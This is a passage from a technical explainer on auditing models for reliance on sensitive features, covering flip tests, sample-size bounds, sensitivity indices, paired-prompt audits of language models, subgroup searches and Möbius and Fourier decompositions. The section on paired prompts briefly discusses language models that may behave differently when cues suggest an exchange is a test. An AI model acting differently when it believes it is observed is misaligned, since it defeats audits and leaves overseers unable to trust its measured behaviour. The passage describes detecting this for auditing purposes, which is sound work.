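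Shapley values divide each term among its members, but influence doesn't. For the five-bit parity with outputs of 1 and −1, each bit's mean squared Shapley value is 0.04, while its influence is 1. Every bit has an influence of 1 in a parity of any length, so flipping a bit once, in any input, shows that the output depends on it.

### How many pairs to test

The procedure for a yes-or-no decision is simple:

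1. Choose the population of inputs. Real applicants show how often the feature matters in practice, and a table with shuffled columns also covers combinations that the data lack.
2. Draw n inputs at random.
3. Copy each one and change only the sensitive feature.
4. Run the model on both versions and count the pairs with different outputs.
5. Report the count with a confidence bound, and keep every pair that differs as evidence.

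Suppose the influence in this population is at least ε. The chance that a random pair shows no difference is then at most 1 − ε, so the chance that all n pairs show none is at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). To keep that chance below δ, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

With 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. Detecting an influence of 0.01 therefore takes about 300 pairs.

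| Influence to detect | Pairs for 95% confidence | Pairs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 47 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 461 |
| 0.001 | 2,996 | 4,606 |
| 0.0001 | 29,958 | 46,052 |

The formula does not depend on the number of features or the order of the interaction. Testing 300 pairs takes 600 runs of the model, far fewer than an exact explanation of one applicant with 16 features needs.

If none of the n pairs differs, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the influence is below about 3/n. If 12 of 1,000 pairs differ, her estimate is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.6% to 2.1%. A single differing pair is enough to show that a deterministic model uses the feature, and the interval describes how often the feature changes the output.

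### Rare conditions

The flip test needs many pairs to detect a feature that rarely affects the output. Suppose a model uses the sensitive feature only when 11 other fair bits are all 1. O'Donnell gives the influence of each bit in a logical AND of n bits as 2^(1−n), which is 1/2048 for 12 bits. The auditor then needs about 6,100 pairs to detect the feature with 95% confidence. For a parity of the same 12 bits, the auditor needs only one pair, although both functions contain an interaction of order 12.

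The Fourier coefficients explain the contrast. A parity has all its weight on one set. In the AND, the sensitive bit belongs to 2,048 sets, each with a coefficient of 1/2048 in absolute value, so the squares of these coefficients add up to 1/2048.

How often the output changes with the sensitive feature depends on the population as well as the model. In the earlier example, the feature mattered only for self-employed newcomers, who made up 4% of real applicants but only about 0.25% of shuffled rows. The test would need 75 pairs if it used real applicants and about 1,200 if it used shuffled rows.

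An auditor who suspects that the feature matters under a particular condition can sample within that condition. *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures* (2020) states that a feature's influence is the average of its influences in the groups formed by fixing other bits, so it can be higher in one group than overall. If the auditor fixes five of the 11 bits at 1, the influence in that group is 1/64 and 192 pairs are enough. In the other 31 groups defined by those five bits, the influence is zero. If she fixes even one bit at the wrong value, she will find nothing, so she should keep some of her pairs for sampling the whole population.

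Suspicions can come from complaints, from unusual combinations in the data, or from the model itself if the auditor can read it. For example, an auditor who had read the medical tree that Huang and Marques-Silva analysed would flip the zone only for patients without petechiae. To estimate the result for the whole population afterwards, she has to weight each group's result by the group's share of that population.

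The raw score is often more informative than the decision. With the five-attribute lender, a single pair of scores is enough to prove reliance, whereas most pairs of decisions are the same. If flipping the sensitive feature never changes the score, it never changes the decision either, provided the cut-off is the same for everyone.

### Numerical outputs and features with many values

For a numerical output, the auditor also wants to know how large the changes are. A standard measure is the total-effect index, also called the total Sobol' index, which comes from global sensitivity analysis, the study of how much each input contributes to the variation of a model's output. It is

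T_i = E[Var(f(X) | all features except i)] / Var(f(X)).

The numerator holds everything else fixed, measures how much the output varies as feature i varies, and averages the result over the inputs. To estimate it, the auditor draws an input X, makes a copy X′ in which she redraws only feature i from its own distribution, and calculates

½ E[(f(X) − f(X′))²].

The factor of ½ is needed because the mean squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance. For a fair bit and outputs of 1 and −1, this quantity equals the influence. Redrawing the bit changes it half the time, and each change in output contributes a squared difference of 4, which gives ½ × ½ × 4 × Inf_i = Inf_i. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) estimates total-effect indices with the Jansen estimator, which averages these half squared differences, and applies them to concepts in a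 text classifier rather than to input columns.

*Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues, 2021) connects these indices with definitions of fairness. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, corresponds to a first-order index of zero. That index measures only what the feature explains on its own. Avoiding disparate treatment corresponds to a total-effect index of zero, which means the sensitive feature doesn't change the output for people who are otherwise the same. For a product of two independent features that each average zero, both first-order indices are 0 and both total-effect indices are 1. The XOR lender is such a product when its features and output are coded as 1 and −1, apart from a possible change of sign.

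Bénesse and colleagues also claim that avoiding disparate treatment on one feature guarantees fairness for every intersection that includes it. This claim holds only for interaction effects. A model that ignores race but uses sex has a total-effect index of zero for race, but it can still treat black women differently from black men.

A feature with a small index can still have an important effect. In the five-attribute lender's score, the sensitive feature has an index of only 4% but determines the outcome for more than a third of applicants. It therefore helps to report the typical and largest changes in the output, in its own units, alongside the index.

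When a feature has many values, redrawing it seldom picks a rare one. If a model penalises one nationality that 1% of applicants hold, only about 2% of redraws will move an applicant into or out of that group. The auditor can instead run each input with every possible value of the feature and record the largest difference between any two outputs for that input. With 50 nationalities and 300 applicants, this takes 15,000 runs.

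### When the features are correlated

Correlations make the index ambiguous, so Bénesse and colleagues define two versions. One includes what the sensitive feature explains through its correlation with other inputs, and the other excludes it. In one of their simulations, the output is twice X, and a sensitive feature S has a correlation of 0.5 with X. The index for S is 0.25 in the first version and 0 in the second. The second version is the one that measures reliance, because the model doesn't use S.

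The second version can also miss a model's use of the sensitive feature, because it varies that feature only over values that occur together with the person's other features. Suppose an application form records both sex and a title, Mr or Ms. If the title always reveals the sex, then sex never varies once the title is fixed, and the index is zero even if the model uses only the sex column. Redrawing sex from its overall distribution avoids this problem but creates unrealistic records, such as men with the title Ms.

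Enouen and Liu point out that when the inputs are correlated, the output's variance no longer splits into separate contributions from each set of features. The index then can't be interpreted as a sum over interactions. The squared differences are still useful because their average is positive if the model relies on the feature anywhere the redraws reach with positive probability, and zero otherwise.

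### Paired prompts for language models

A language model has no column for race or sex, so auditors write two prompts that differ in a name, a stated attribute or some other cue. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, gives models identical résumés under different names and poses three hiring questions, including how qualified the candidate is. Auditors can test a safety-relevant cue in the same way, by giving a model the same request with and without a sentence saying that the exchange is a test and comparing the model's behavior.

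A language model's output is usually sampled partly at random, so two runs can differ even if the prompts are identical. Suppose a model recommends an interview with probability 0.7 when the prompt has one name and 0.6 when it has another. If an auditor runs each prompt once, the two answers will differ 46% of the time. But two runs with the same name also differ 42% of the time for the first name and 48% for the second, so the 46% mostly reflects random sampling rather than the effect of the name.

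The remedy is to run each version at least twice and subtract. If the two probabilities are p and q, then

disagreement between versions − average disagreement within versions = (p − q)².

In the example, this is 0.46 − 0.45 = 0.01, the square of the true difference of 0.1. If the system reports answer probabilities, the auditor can avoid the problem by comparing p and q directly. Setting the randomness to zero also helps, although some hosted systems still give varying answers, and customers may use a different setting.

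Many studies report the average difference between groups, which takes far fewer runs to estimate than the squared difference. If the name shifts the probability from 0.6 to 0.7 in every prompt, about 180 pairs put the average difference two standard errors above zero. Doing the same for the squared difference takes about 8,500 prompts with two runs of each version. But the average difference, like a signed Shapley average and unlike the squared difference, can cancel out if the name helps a candidate in some prompts and hurts her in others.

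Repeating each prompt reduces the total number of runs needed. With 50 runs of each version, 21 prompts would be enough in this example, for a total of 2,100 runs instead of about 34,000. But 21 prompts cover few situations and could easily miss a rare condition.

### What recent paired audits found

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) is a large audit of this kind, covering 14 language models from GPT-3.5 to recent frontier models. It adapts a method that economists use to test employers with fictitious applicants. For each model, it scored 24,024 pairs that differed in race-coded names, based on 6,007 real US job postings. For 13 of the models, it also scored 48,048 pairs that differed in gender.

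The bias reversed direction between model generations. Only one model favoured White-coded names, and it also favoured male-coded names. Models that favoured Black-coded names tended to favour female-coded names too.

A sample of this size could detect very small effects. If a deterministic model had given the same answer in all 24,024 pairs, the 95% upper bound on the name's influence would be about 0.012%, or somewhat higher because each posting appears in about four pairs. But directional bias is an average difference, so a model could show none overall and still react to names in opposite ways for different jobs. An auditor should therefore also check how often, and by how much, the answers differed within individual pairs.

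Results from other audits vary widely. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who tested decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage with applications that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after statistical correction. Asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them had effects comparable to those of the names.

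The same review of earlier work describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts. Different cues for the same group changed the models' responses in only partly overlapping ways, so the size and even the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. A null result for one set of names is therefore weak evidence that a stated attribute would also have no effect, and a result from a rating task may not apply to a system that ranks people.

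A null result is even weaker evidence when the feature is a cue that the input is a test. The auditor can delete the sentence that announces the test, but an artificial scenario or an implausibly tidy request may still give it away. Both versions then contain the cue, so the comparison shows no difference even if the model behaves differently in real use. Basing the pairs on real requests reduces this problem.

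### Edits that change too much or too little

A name may suggest age, class or religion as well as race or gender, and an unusual name may affect a model simply because it is unusual. To separate these effects, the auditor can use several names for each group and compare names within a group as well as between groups. If switching groups changes 8% of decisions and switching names within a group changes 7%, most of the 8% is due to individual names.

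Edits can also change too little. Raising an applicant's age from 30 to 60 while leaving ten years of work history and a recent graduation date produces a contradictory application. The model may react to the contradiction, or it may infer her age from the dates and ignore the edited number. (Proxies raise this problem in a more general form.)

Some flips produce combinations of features that no real person could have. As with the extended support, this weakens a positive result but not a null one. An auditor can mark the implausible pairs in advance and report them separately. A flip test on real applicants changes only one feature at a time, so it stays closer to the data than SHAP, which mixes many features from different people.

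### Is it the model that people actually face?

A provider may, even without intending to deceive, give the auditor a model that differs from the one making real decisions. The deployed system may use a newer version of the model, different instructions, an extra filter or a different cut-off. The reversal between model generations in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* shows that a result for one version may not hold for the next.

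Testing the live system is the best protection. Where that isn't possible, the auditor can collect real decisions from the people who received them, run the same inputs through the audited model and compare the results. The sample-size formula applies here too. If 300 randomly chosen decisions from a deterministic system all match, she can be 95% confident that the live system and the audited model disagree on fewer than about 1% of cases. They could still differ in rare cases, and the comparison covers only the period in which the decisions were made. She should rerun a fixed set of pairs after each update.

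### The causal objection

A flip changes only the recorded attribute. If a woman had been born a man, her education, career and income might also have been different, so one can object that changing "female" to "male" on her application doesn't show how the lender would have treated her as a man. A stronger objection is that race and sex can't be separated from a person's other circumstances, because much of their social meaning consists of the circumstances that the test holds fixed.

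Bénesse and colleagues use college admissions to separate the direct and indirect paths by which gender can affect an outcome. Suppose one department admits 60% of applicants and another admits 20%, and neither considers gender. If 75% of men and 25% of women apply to the first department, and the rest apply to the second, the college admits 50% of men and 30% of women. A flip test on the admission rule finds no effect because gender affects admission only through the choice of department, which the test holds fixed. In their terms, a total-effect index that excludes correlations rules out a direct link from gender to the decision if it is zero. To rule out the indirect path, the index that includes correlations must also be zero.

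The objection is therefore right that a null result from a flip test doesn't show that women and men have equal chances, or that the admission rule is fair. It has less force against the narrower claim that a model uses the value in its sex column. That value is an input, so the auditor can change it and see whether the output changes. The result is a fact about the model, whatever one believes about the nature of sex or race.

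The objection is stronger for language models. A name is linked to a social group only by association, and changing the name shows how the model reacts to that name. If names and stated attributes were interchangeable ways of changing a person's race, they would produce similar results. Tonneau and colleagues found that they often don't, so an auditor should report which cue she changed and not describe the result as the effect of race itself.

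## When the sensitive feature is not a single input column

A flip test requires a sensitive column whose value can be changed. Developers often remove race, sex and similar attributes before training, but the remaining columns may still reveal them. A column that reveals a removed attribute, such as a postcode, is called a proxy. Auditors usually look for proxies by checking each column's correlation with the attribute, but this misses joint proxies, which are sets of columns that reveal the attribute only in combination.

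Suppose a lender's data contain three independent binary columns, each evenly split between 0 and 1. Each applicant also has a group label that the model never sees. The label is the XOR of the three columns, so it is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. As in the earlier parity examples, no single column or pair of columns is correlated with the label, but all three together determine it. A model that approves applicants with an odd number of 1s therefore approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0.

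Flipping any of the three bits reverses every decision, so the flip test shows that the model uses these columns. It doesn't show that the columns together amount to a protected attribute. To find that out, the auditor can take four steps:

1. Obtain group labels for a sample of applicants.
2. Compare the model's average output between the groups.
3. Train a flexible predictor of the label from the model's inputs, and test it on people it has not seen.
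4. Treat the suspected columns as one player and recompute the scores.

### Comparing the groups

The comparison requires only labels and decisions. Kearns and colleagues define an auditor who sees the protected attributes, the decisions and the true outcomes, but may not know which other inputs the model has.

In the three-bit example, the approval rates are 100% and 0%. If the model's decisions were unrelated to the label, ten labelled applicants would split perfectly by group about once in 500 samples. Detecting smaller gaps requires larger samples. With approval rates near 50%, the auditor needs about 200 people per group for a gap of 10 percentage points to be two standard errors above zero.

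This comparison can detect a high-order interaction without any search. If the three bits are independent of everything else in the application, the gap between the groups is twice the absolute value of the Fourier coefficient of the three bits together. Effects of single columns and pairs do not affect this gap.

But a gap doesn't prove that the model reconstructs the label. The lender that used only income also had unequal approval rates, because income differed between the groups. Adjusting for all the model's inputs would remove the gap for every deterministic model, including those that reconstruct the label, since two people with identical inputs always get the same output.

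### Predicting the label from the inputs

If the inputs together contain no information about the group label, neither does any output computed from them. More generally, suppose the groups are equal in size and the best possible predictor using these inputs identifies the group correctly with probability a. The approval rates can then differ by at most 2a − 1, because the decision can itself be used to guess the group. If the first group is approved at rate p and the second at a lower rate q, guessing "first group" for every approved applicant and "second group" for every rejected one is right with probability ½ + (p − q)/2, which cannot exceed a. A best accuracy of 55% therefore limits the gap to 10 percentage points.

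A trained predictor may fall well short of the best possible one. In the three-bit example, a logistic regression without interaction terms would be right only half the time. A decision tree that picks one column at a time has no basis for choosing any of the three bits first, because none of them improves the prediction alone.

With 20 yes-or-no columns, the auditor can check all 1,140 triples. Each triple divides the sample into eight cells, so 4,000 labelled people would give about 500 per cell. Some triples will appear predictive by luck, so she should test the best ones on new people. High accuracy there shows that the inputs reveal the label, but low accuracy may only mean that the predictor was unsuitable.

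### Treating several columns as one player

An auditor who suspects a set of columns can give the whole set a single score. Xu and colleagues divide the features into groups and compute Shapley values for a game in which each group is one player, so the method keeps all of a group's features or none of them. Their method searches for the groups, but the auditor can use her suspected set directly.

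For an approved applicant, with removed bits averaged out, the only nonzero Möbius coefficient is ½. Its order depends on how the auditor divides the columns:

| Players | Order of the interaction | Möbius coefficient of each single player | Shapley value of each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate bits | 3 | 0 | 0.167 |
| First two bits merged | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| All three bits merged | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

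Merging all three bits into one player turns a third-order interaction into a first-order score. In general, the coefficient of a set of players is the sum of the coefficients of all feature sets that include at least one column from each of those players and no columns from any other player.

The same decision rule can have different orders in different data formats. Suppose a lender numbers eight regions from 0 to 7 and approves applicants from regions 1, 2, 4 and 7. If the region is one column, the rule has order 1. If the developer stores the region as three binary digits, the approved regions become 001, 010, 100 and 111, and the rule is a three-bit parity, which has order 3. An order-2 explanation lists the rule as a single effect in the first format but has no entry for it in the second.

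Adding up the scores of separate columns can give a different answer from merging the columns. For the three bits alone, both methods give 0.5. But if the model has a four-way term that joins the three bits with income, the bits' separate Shapley values add up to 3/4 of that term. Merging the bits reduces their share to 1/2, because the merged set and income count as two equal players.

Merging doesn't prevent cancellation. If the auditor merges race and gender for the XOR lender and keeps the white man as the baseline, the merged player's score for the black woman is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The auditor still needs to use varied reference data and explain more than one input.

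A nonzero score for the merged player shows that the model uses the columns, but it may use them for reasons unrelated to the label. Comparing the player's average signed score between the groups helps, because the averages would be equal if the columns' contribution were unrelated to the label. In the three-bit example, the averages are 0.5 and −0.5.

Merging also avoids some impossible records, because merged columns take their replacement values from the same reference row. If sex and title form one player, the model never receives a record of a man with the title Ms. In a text, the auditor can treat a whole name as one player even if the model splits it into several tokens. She can also merge a graduation date and a work history that together suggest a person's age.

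### How encoding changes a score

Developers also change features before training, for example by sorting ages into ranges or combining small racial categories. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) measured how much such choices affect SHAP scores. They used census data on 46,144 people in Virginia and trained XGBoost models to predict whether a person's income was above $50,000.

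In one experiment, researchers sorted age into 5 or 10 ranges, retrained the model and compared the rank of age in each person's explanation. Age's rank moved by as many as 20 places for some people. When age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. The average importance of age rose with the number of ranges.

For race, they compared separate categories (White, Black, Asian and other) with versions that kept one category separate and combined the rest. Every combined version lowered the average importance of race. Keeping only "White" separate lowered the average slightly but greatly reduced the share of people for whom race was the most important feature. Keeping only "Asian" separate lowered both figures substantially. However, among the few people for whom race was still the most important feature, its average importance score was higher than before.

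These experiments changed the model as well as the explanation. A model that sees only age ranges has less information about age and may really use it less, so a lower score isn't necessarily misleading. Hwang and colleagues also give an example with a fixed model, in which sorting age into 12 ranges of equal width lowered age's rank from first to fifth. The example covers only one person. The paper also gives two different values for the original score (0.99 and −0.59), so the ranks are probably more reliable than the scores.

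Recording a feature as a range can lower its score. If the explanation records only whether a person is under 50, replacing a 30-year-old's age with that of a reference person aged 45 changes nothing. The more reference people are also under 50, the smaller the score for age. Comparing a black applicant only with other black applicants hides the effect of race in the same way.

Many models represent a category as several yes-or-no columns, one per value (one-hot encoding). Hwang and colleagues point out that an explanation may attribute a non-smoker's low predicted risk of lung cancer to both "smoker = no" and "smoker = yes", or to only one of them. They add up the scores of all the race columns to measure the effect of race. SHAP can also create a person with two races or none if it replaces these columns separately, so merging them into one player seems safer.

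Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover such data preparation. The auditor should ask for the original attribute and the code that encodes it, and treat the encoding as part of the model. She can then change a person's actual age and let the code assign the age range.

### When group averages are equal

A model can also combine a hidden label with another feature so that the group averages are equal. Suppose the lender approves an applicant when exactly one of two things is true: she belongs to group 1, or she is a new customer. If half of each group are new customers, the approval rates are:

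| | Existing customers | New customers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Group 1 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The group comparison shows no gap, although the model treats the groups in opposite ways. If the label is again the XOR of three columns, the decision is a four-bit parity. Merging those three columns into one player reduces the parity to an order-2 interaction between that player and customer status, whose individual Möbius coefficients are both zero. The auditor can still discover that the inputs predict the label, but she has to compare the groups separately among new and existing customers to see how the model uses the label.

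She may not know which column to choose. If there are 17 other yes-or-no columns, she can compare the groups within each value of each column, which takes 34 comparisons. If the relevant bit is the XOR of two columns, she has to compare the groups within each combination of values for all 136 pairs of columns, which takes 544 comparisons. With 20 yes-or-no attributes in total, each attribute in a subgroup's definition can be fixed at 1, fixed at 0 or ignored, which gives about 3.5 billion definitions.

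*Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) recounts a court case that raised the same problem, *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*. Five Black women sued over a seniority system. The court refused to let them sue specifically on behalf of Black women, and the judge was concerned that protected classes would proliferate.

### Searching all subgroups

Kearns and colleagues measure the disparity for a subgroup by multiplying its share of the population by the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate. For black women in the XOR loan example, this is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. For each of the 32 groups in the five-attribute parity, it is only about 0.016. The weighting is reasonable because estimates for small groups are unreliable, but with a tolerance of 0.02, a lender could approve everyone in half of these groups and nobody in the others and still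 pass.

They prove that finding the worst subgroup is equivalent to a problem called weak agnostic learning. The learner has a fixed class of rules, none of which needs to fit the data perfectly, and must find one that predicts somewhat better than guessing whenever a sufficiently good rule exists. The connection is easiest to see when the overall approval rate is 50%:

- If a subgroup has a disparity of γ, membership in it predicts the decision with an accuracy of ½ + 2γ, after reversing the prediction if necessary. For black women, the rule "approved unless a black woman" is right 75% of the time.
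- If a rule in the class predicts decisions from the protected attributes better than guessing, the people it selects form a subgroup with a disparity.

Agnostic learning is hard in the worst case, even for simple classes of rules. Kearns and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, for some data distributions no algorithm can audit all subgroups in polynomial time. This holds whether subgroups are defined by combinations of yes-or-no attributes or by a cut-off on a weighted sum of attributes. Real audits may still be feasible, because the equivalence between auditing and agnostic learning holds for each distribution separately, so a learning method that works on a particular data set can also audit it.

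Their practical audit uses linear regression to look for subgroups defined by weighted sums. In their later experiments, fairness limits on single attributes left much larger subgroup disparities than limits on subgroups did, on every data set except the one on bar exams. On the crime data, an exhaustive check of 400 subgroups defined by two racial attributes found that 61% had a disparity above 0.02 when the model was trained without fairness limits. For a group that makes up 10% of the population, a disparity of 0.02 means a difference of 20 percentage points in false positive rates.

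Kearns and colleagues warn that the regression can miss larger disparities, so whatever it finds is a lower bound. For the XOR lender with evenly split attributes, a linear regression of the decision on race and gender has zero coefficients, and the search finds nothing. Yet black women are a subgroup of the type it searches for, since they are the people whose race and gender bits add up to 2. An auditor who suspects such interactions should use a learner that can represent them, or check small combinations exhaustively.

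### Later work on subgroup audits

Theoretical progress since then has been limited. For normally distributed features, Hsu and colleagues give an efficient approximate audit for subgroups on one side of a plane through the centre of the data. If the plane can be anywhere, they show that deciding whether a disadvantaged subgroup exists is hard under cryptographic assumptions. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends the hardness results to planes through the centre. This does not contradict the efficient audit, which runs in polynomial time only when the required accuracy is fixed. Attributes such as race and sex are not normally distributed, so the audit's guarantee does not cover them.

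Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025) propose a more practical approach in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*. They search for the combination of attribute values whose share among approved applicants differs most from its share among refused ones. To avoid listing every subgroup, they use mixed-integer optimisation, a method for problems that include yes-or-no choices. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that the same subgroups have the largest disparity under Kearns and colleagues' measure.

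The data required grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, but it can still be large. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, Němeček and colleagues' bound requires about 142,000 approved and 142,000 refused applicants to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the true maximum is no more than 0.05 above the measured one. Such bounds are usually cautious, so smaller samples may be enough in practice. Hsu and colleagues add that optimisation software can miss a subgroup because of numerical errors or shortcuts in the search. Finding no subgroup is therefore weaker evidence than finding one, which the auditor can check directly.

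Subgroup audits can also mistake separate effects for interactions. Suppose a language model rates a Hindu woman 3 points higher on anxiety than a Hindu man, and a Muslim man 4 points higher on depression. If the effects add up, a Muslim woman's ratings are a Euclidean distance of 5 points from the Hindu man's, further than either effect alone. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) tested a common criterion that flags such cases. On synthetic data with no interactions, it wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 of 738 subgroups, versus 0.09 for their alternative, which compares each subgroup with the sum of the separate effects.

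The alternative flagged an average of 3% of subgroups in the ratings that 13 open language models gave to fictional Indian people. Changing the labels for the same person also revealed an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the models. The main sample had too few cases to test that interaction. The main search also covered only pairs of attribute values, so it would miss a three-way parity, where every pair has exactly the average that separate effects predict. The ratings describe what the models attribute to people and don't measure discrimination in actual decisions.

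### When group labels are unavailable

Without group labels, an auditor can't tell whether the model treats the groups differently. Suppose applicants in two cities have the same column values and receive the same decisions. In one city, the group label is the XOR of three columns, and the lender approves only one group. In the other, the label is unrelated to the columns, and the lender approves half of each group. No test that uses only the column values and decisions can distinguish the cities.

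She can still find out which columns the model uses. If changing all the suspected columns together never changes the output, whatever the other inputs are, the model doesn't get the label from those columns. If the output does change, she needs outside information to tell whether the columns reveal the group.

One source is another data set that contains the labels and the same columns. The auditor can train a predictor on it, apply that predictor to the lender's applicants and compare the inferred groups. If the true groups are equal in size, the predictor is right 80% of the time in each, and its errors are unrelated to the decisions, a true gap of 20 percentage points will appear as 12.

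The predictor's errors may well be related to the decisions, because the predictor and the lender's model use the same columns. Suppose the predictor guesses the group from postcode and is right for 60% of applicants in each group. If the lender also decides by postcode alone, the inferred groups can have approval rates of 100% and 0% when the true gap is 20 points. The relationship between the columns and the label may also differ between the two data sets. The auditor should describe the result as a comparison of inferred groups and check it against real labels for at least a small random sample of applicants.

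## Finding the interaction with Möbius and Fourier decompositions

A flip test can show that a model uses a sensitive feature, but not which other features it acts with. A full Möbius decomposition lists those combinations directly. Because it includes every order of interaction, it can also show whether the model relies on the feature at all, but computing it exactly is feasible only when there are few features. Faster methods depend on assumptions that a high-order interaction may break.

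### The exact transform

The calculation has two steps:

1. Run the model to get v(S) for every set S of features to keep.
2. Take each feature in turn. For every set that contains it, subtract the current entry for the same set without it.

For the black woman whose application the XOR lender refused, with a white man as the baseline, the entries change as follows:

| Features kept | v(S) | After subtracting for race | After subtracting for gender |
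|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| race | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| gender | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| race and gender | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The last column contains the Möbius coefficients. For 20 features, there are 1,048,576 sets and about 10.5 million subtractions, which a laptop can do quickly. Running the model takes much longer. With 100 reference rows instead of one baseline, the auditor needs more than 100 million runs to explain one input.

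The full list reproduces v(S) exactly for every S. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, under modest assumptions, the Möbius transform gives the only complete account of a function's interactions relative to a given baseline. An auditor with the full list therefore doesn't have to worry about how an index divides up the larger interactions.

### What one transform settles

Suppose all 20 features are yes-or-no, and the explained input differs from the baseline in every one of them. Each set S then corresponds to a different input, so the transform covers every possible input. If every coefficient that involves the sensitive feature is zero, the model's output doesn't depend on that feature for any input.

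The same conclusion holds with averaged reference data if the features are binary, independent, and take both values in the data. If the reference data contain only the applicant's own value of the sensitive feature, the feature still scores zero at every order.

Features with more than two values are harder to handle. If each of 20 features has three possible values, there are about 3.5 billion possible inputs. A transform with a single baseline uses 1,048,576 of them, or 0.03%.

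Averaging over reference data doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a model uses only an applicant's age band and returns 0 for the youngest band, 0.5 for the middle one and 1 for the oldest. If the three bands are equally common, the average output is 0.5. For someone in the middle band, v(none) and v(age) are both 0.5, so the coefficient for age is zero, as are all higher-order coefficients. Yet moving this person to either of the other bands would change the output by 0.5.

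To find this out, the auditor would have to explain the model's output for someone from another band. But once she explains every combination of values, ordinary Shapley values over the extended support detect reliance without the higher orders. A flip test usually takes even less computation. A full transform mainly adds information about which features act together.

If a lender penalises age only for self-employed newcomers, an auditor who knows those two conditions can identify whom the rule affects and decide where to sample more cases.

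Once a flip test has found an applicant whose result depends on the sensitive feature, the auditor can also look for the features it interacts with by changing one other feature at a time, flipping the sensitive feature again, and comparing the effect with the original one. For an older self-employed newcomer, changing her employment status removes the effect of age, while changing an irrelevant feature does not. In a parity function, changing any other relevant bit reverses the direction of the effect. With 20 yes-or-no features, testing the other 19 takes 38 extra runs.

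Any change in the effect shows an interaction, but an unchanged effect is weaker evidence that there is none. If either of two conditions is enough to activate the sensitive feature, and the applicant meets both, removing one makes no difference. The auditor should therefore repeat the check for several applicants. The check also doesn't measure how much each interaction contributes across all the masked inputs, which is what a decomposition is for.

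### Parities and conjunctions

A decomposition is easier to find and to read if most of its coefficients are zero. Whether they are depends on the building blocks.

A Möbius decomposition builds v from conjunctions, each of which contributes only when all the features in its set are present. A Fourier decomposition builds the same function from parities. The Fourier coefficients in the section on flip tests described how the output varies over inputs, but the same transform works on v(S), where each feature is either kept or replaced. The coefficient of a set T is

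F(T) = the average of (−1)^|S∩T| v(S) over all sets S.

A parity of ten bits with outputs of 1 and −1 has one nonzero Fourier coefficient. With a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones, all 1,024 of its Möbius coefficients are nonzero, and the largest is 1,024. A conjunction of d bits has only one nonzero Möbius coefficient, but it has 2^d nonzero Fourier coefficients (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*).

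The choice of reference data changes the picture again:

| Function of ten bits, explained at all ones | Nonzero Möbius coefficients | Largest in size | Nonzero Fourier coefficients | Largest in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, baseline of all zeros | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 | 1 |
| Conjunction, baseline of all zeros | 1 | 1 | 1,024 | 0.001 |
| Parity, removed bits averaged out | 1 | 1 | 1,024 | 0.001 |
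| Conjunction, removed bits averaged out | 1,024 | 0.001 | 1,024 | 0.056 |

When missing features are averaged out, v(S) for a ten-bit parity is zero unless S includes all ten bits, so v is a conjunction in S. An auditor therefore needs to consider both the model and how the explanation replaces missing features when choosing between the Möbius and Fourier bases.

The Fourier basis also explains some of the zeros that Shapley values produce. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, list formulas for converting Fourier coefficients into other scores. The Shapley value of feature i is

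−2 × Σ F(S)/|S|, summed over all sets S that contain i and have an odd number of members.

Fourier terms of even order don't contribute to Shapley values. For the XOR lender and the same two people, the only nonzero Fourier coefficients are ½ for the empty set and −½ for the pair. In the two-of-four fraud model, apart from the constant, only the pairs and the full set have nonzero coefficients. All of these sets have even size, so every Shapley value is zero in both cases.

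All the odd-order coefficients vanish exactly when v(S) equals v of the remaining features for every set S. This means the output stays the same if every feature taken from the applicant is taken from the baseline instead, and vice versa. An auditor who sees a row of zero Shapley values can test for this symmetry with a few pairs of runs.

### Why noise grows in the Möbius basis

Errors in v add up in high-order Möbius coefficients, as in the checkerboard experiment. If each value of v has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the Möbius coefficient of a ten-feature set has an error of about 0.32, because it is a signed sum of 1,024 values. A Fourier coefficient is a signed average of those values, so its error is about 0.0003.

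For a ten-way conjunction with a true coefficient of 1, an error of 0.32 is large but may be tolerable. Errors for the other sets are a bigger problem because their true coefficients are zero. Noise alone produces an estimate of around 0.06 for a typical set of five features, and there are 252 such sets.

Non-random errors can be even worse, because they may all add up. In *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026) replace the model with a simpler function that makes Shapley scores fast to calculate. They show that if this substitute is wrong by at most ε for every set, the error is at most 2ε for a Shapley value, 4ε for a pair and 2^k × ε for a k-way interaction. With an ε of 0.01, the bound for a ten-way interaction is 10.24, which is useless for an output between 0 and 1.

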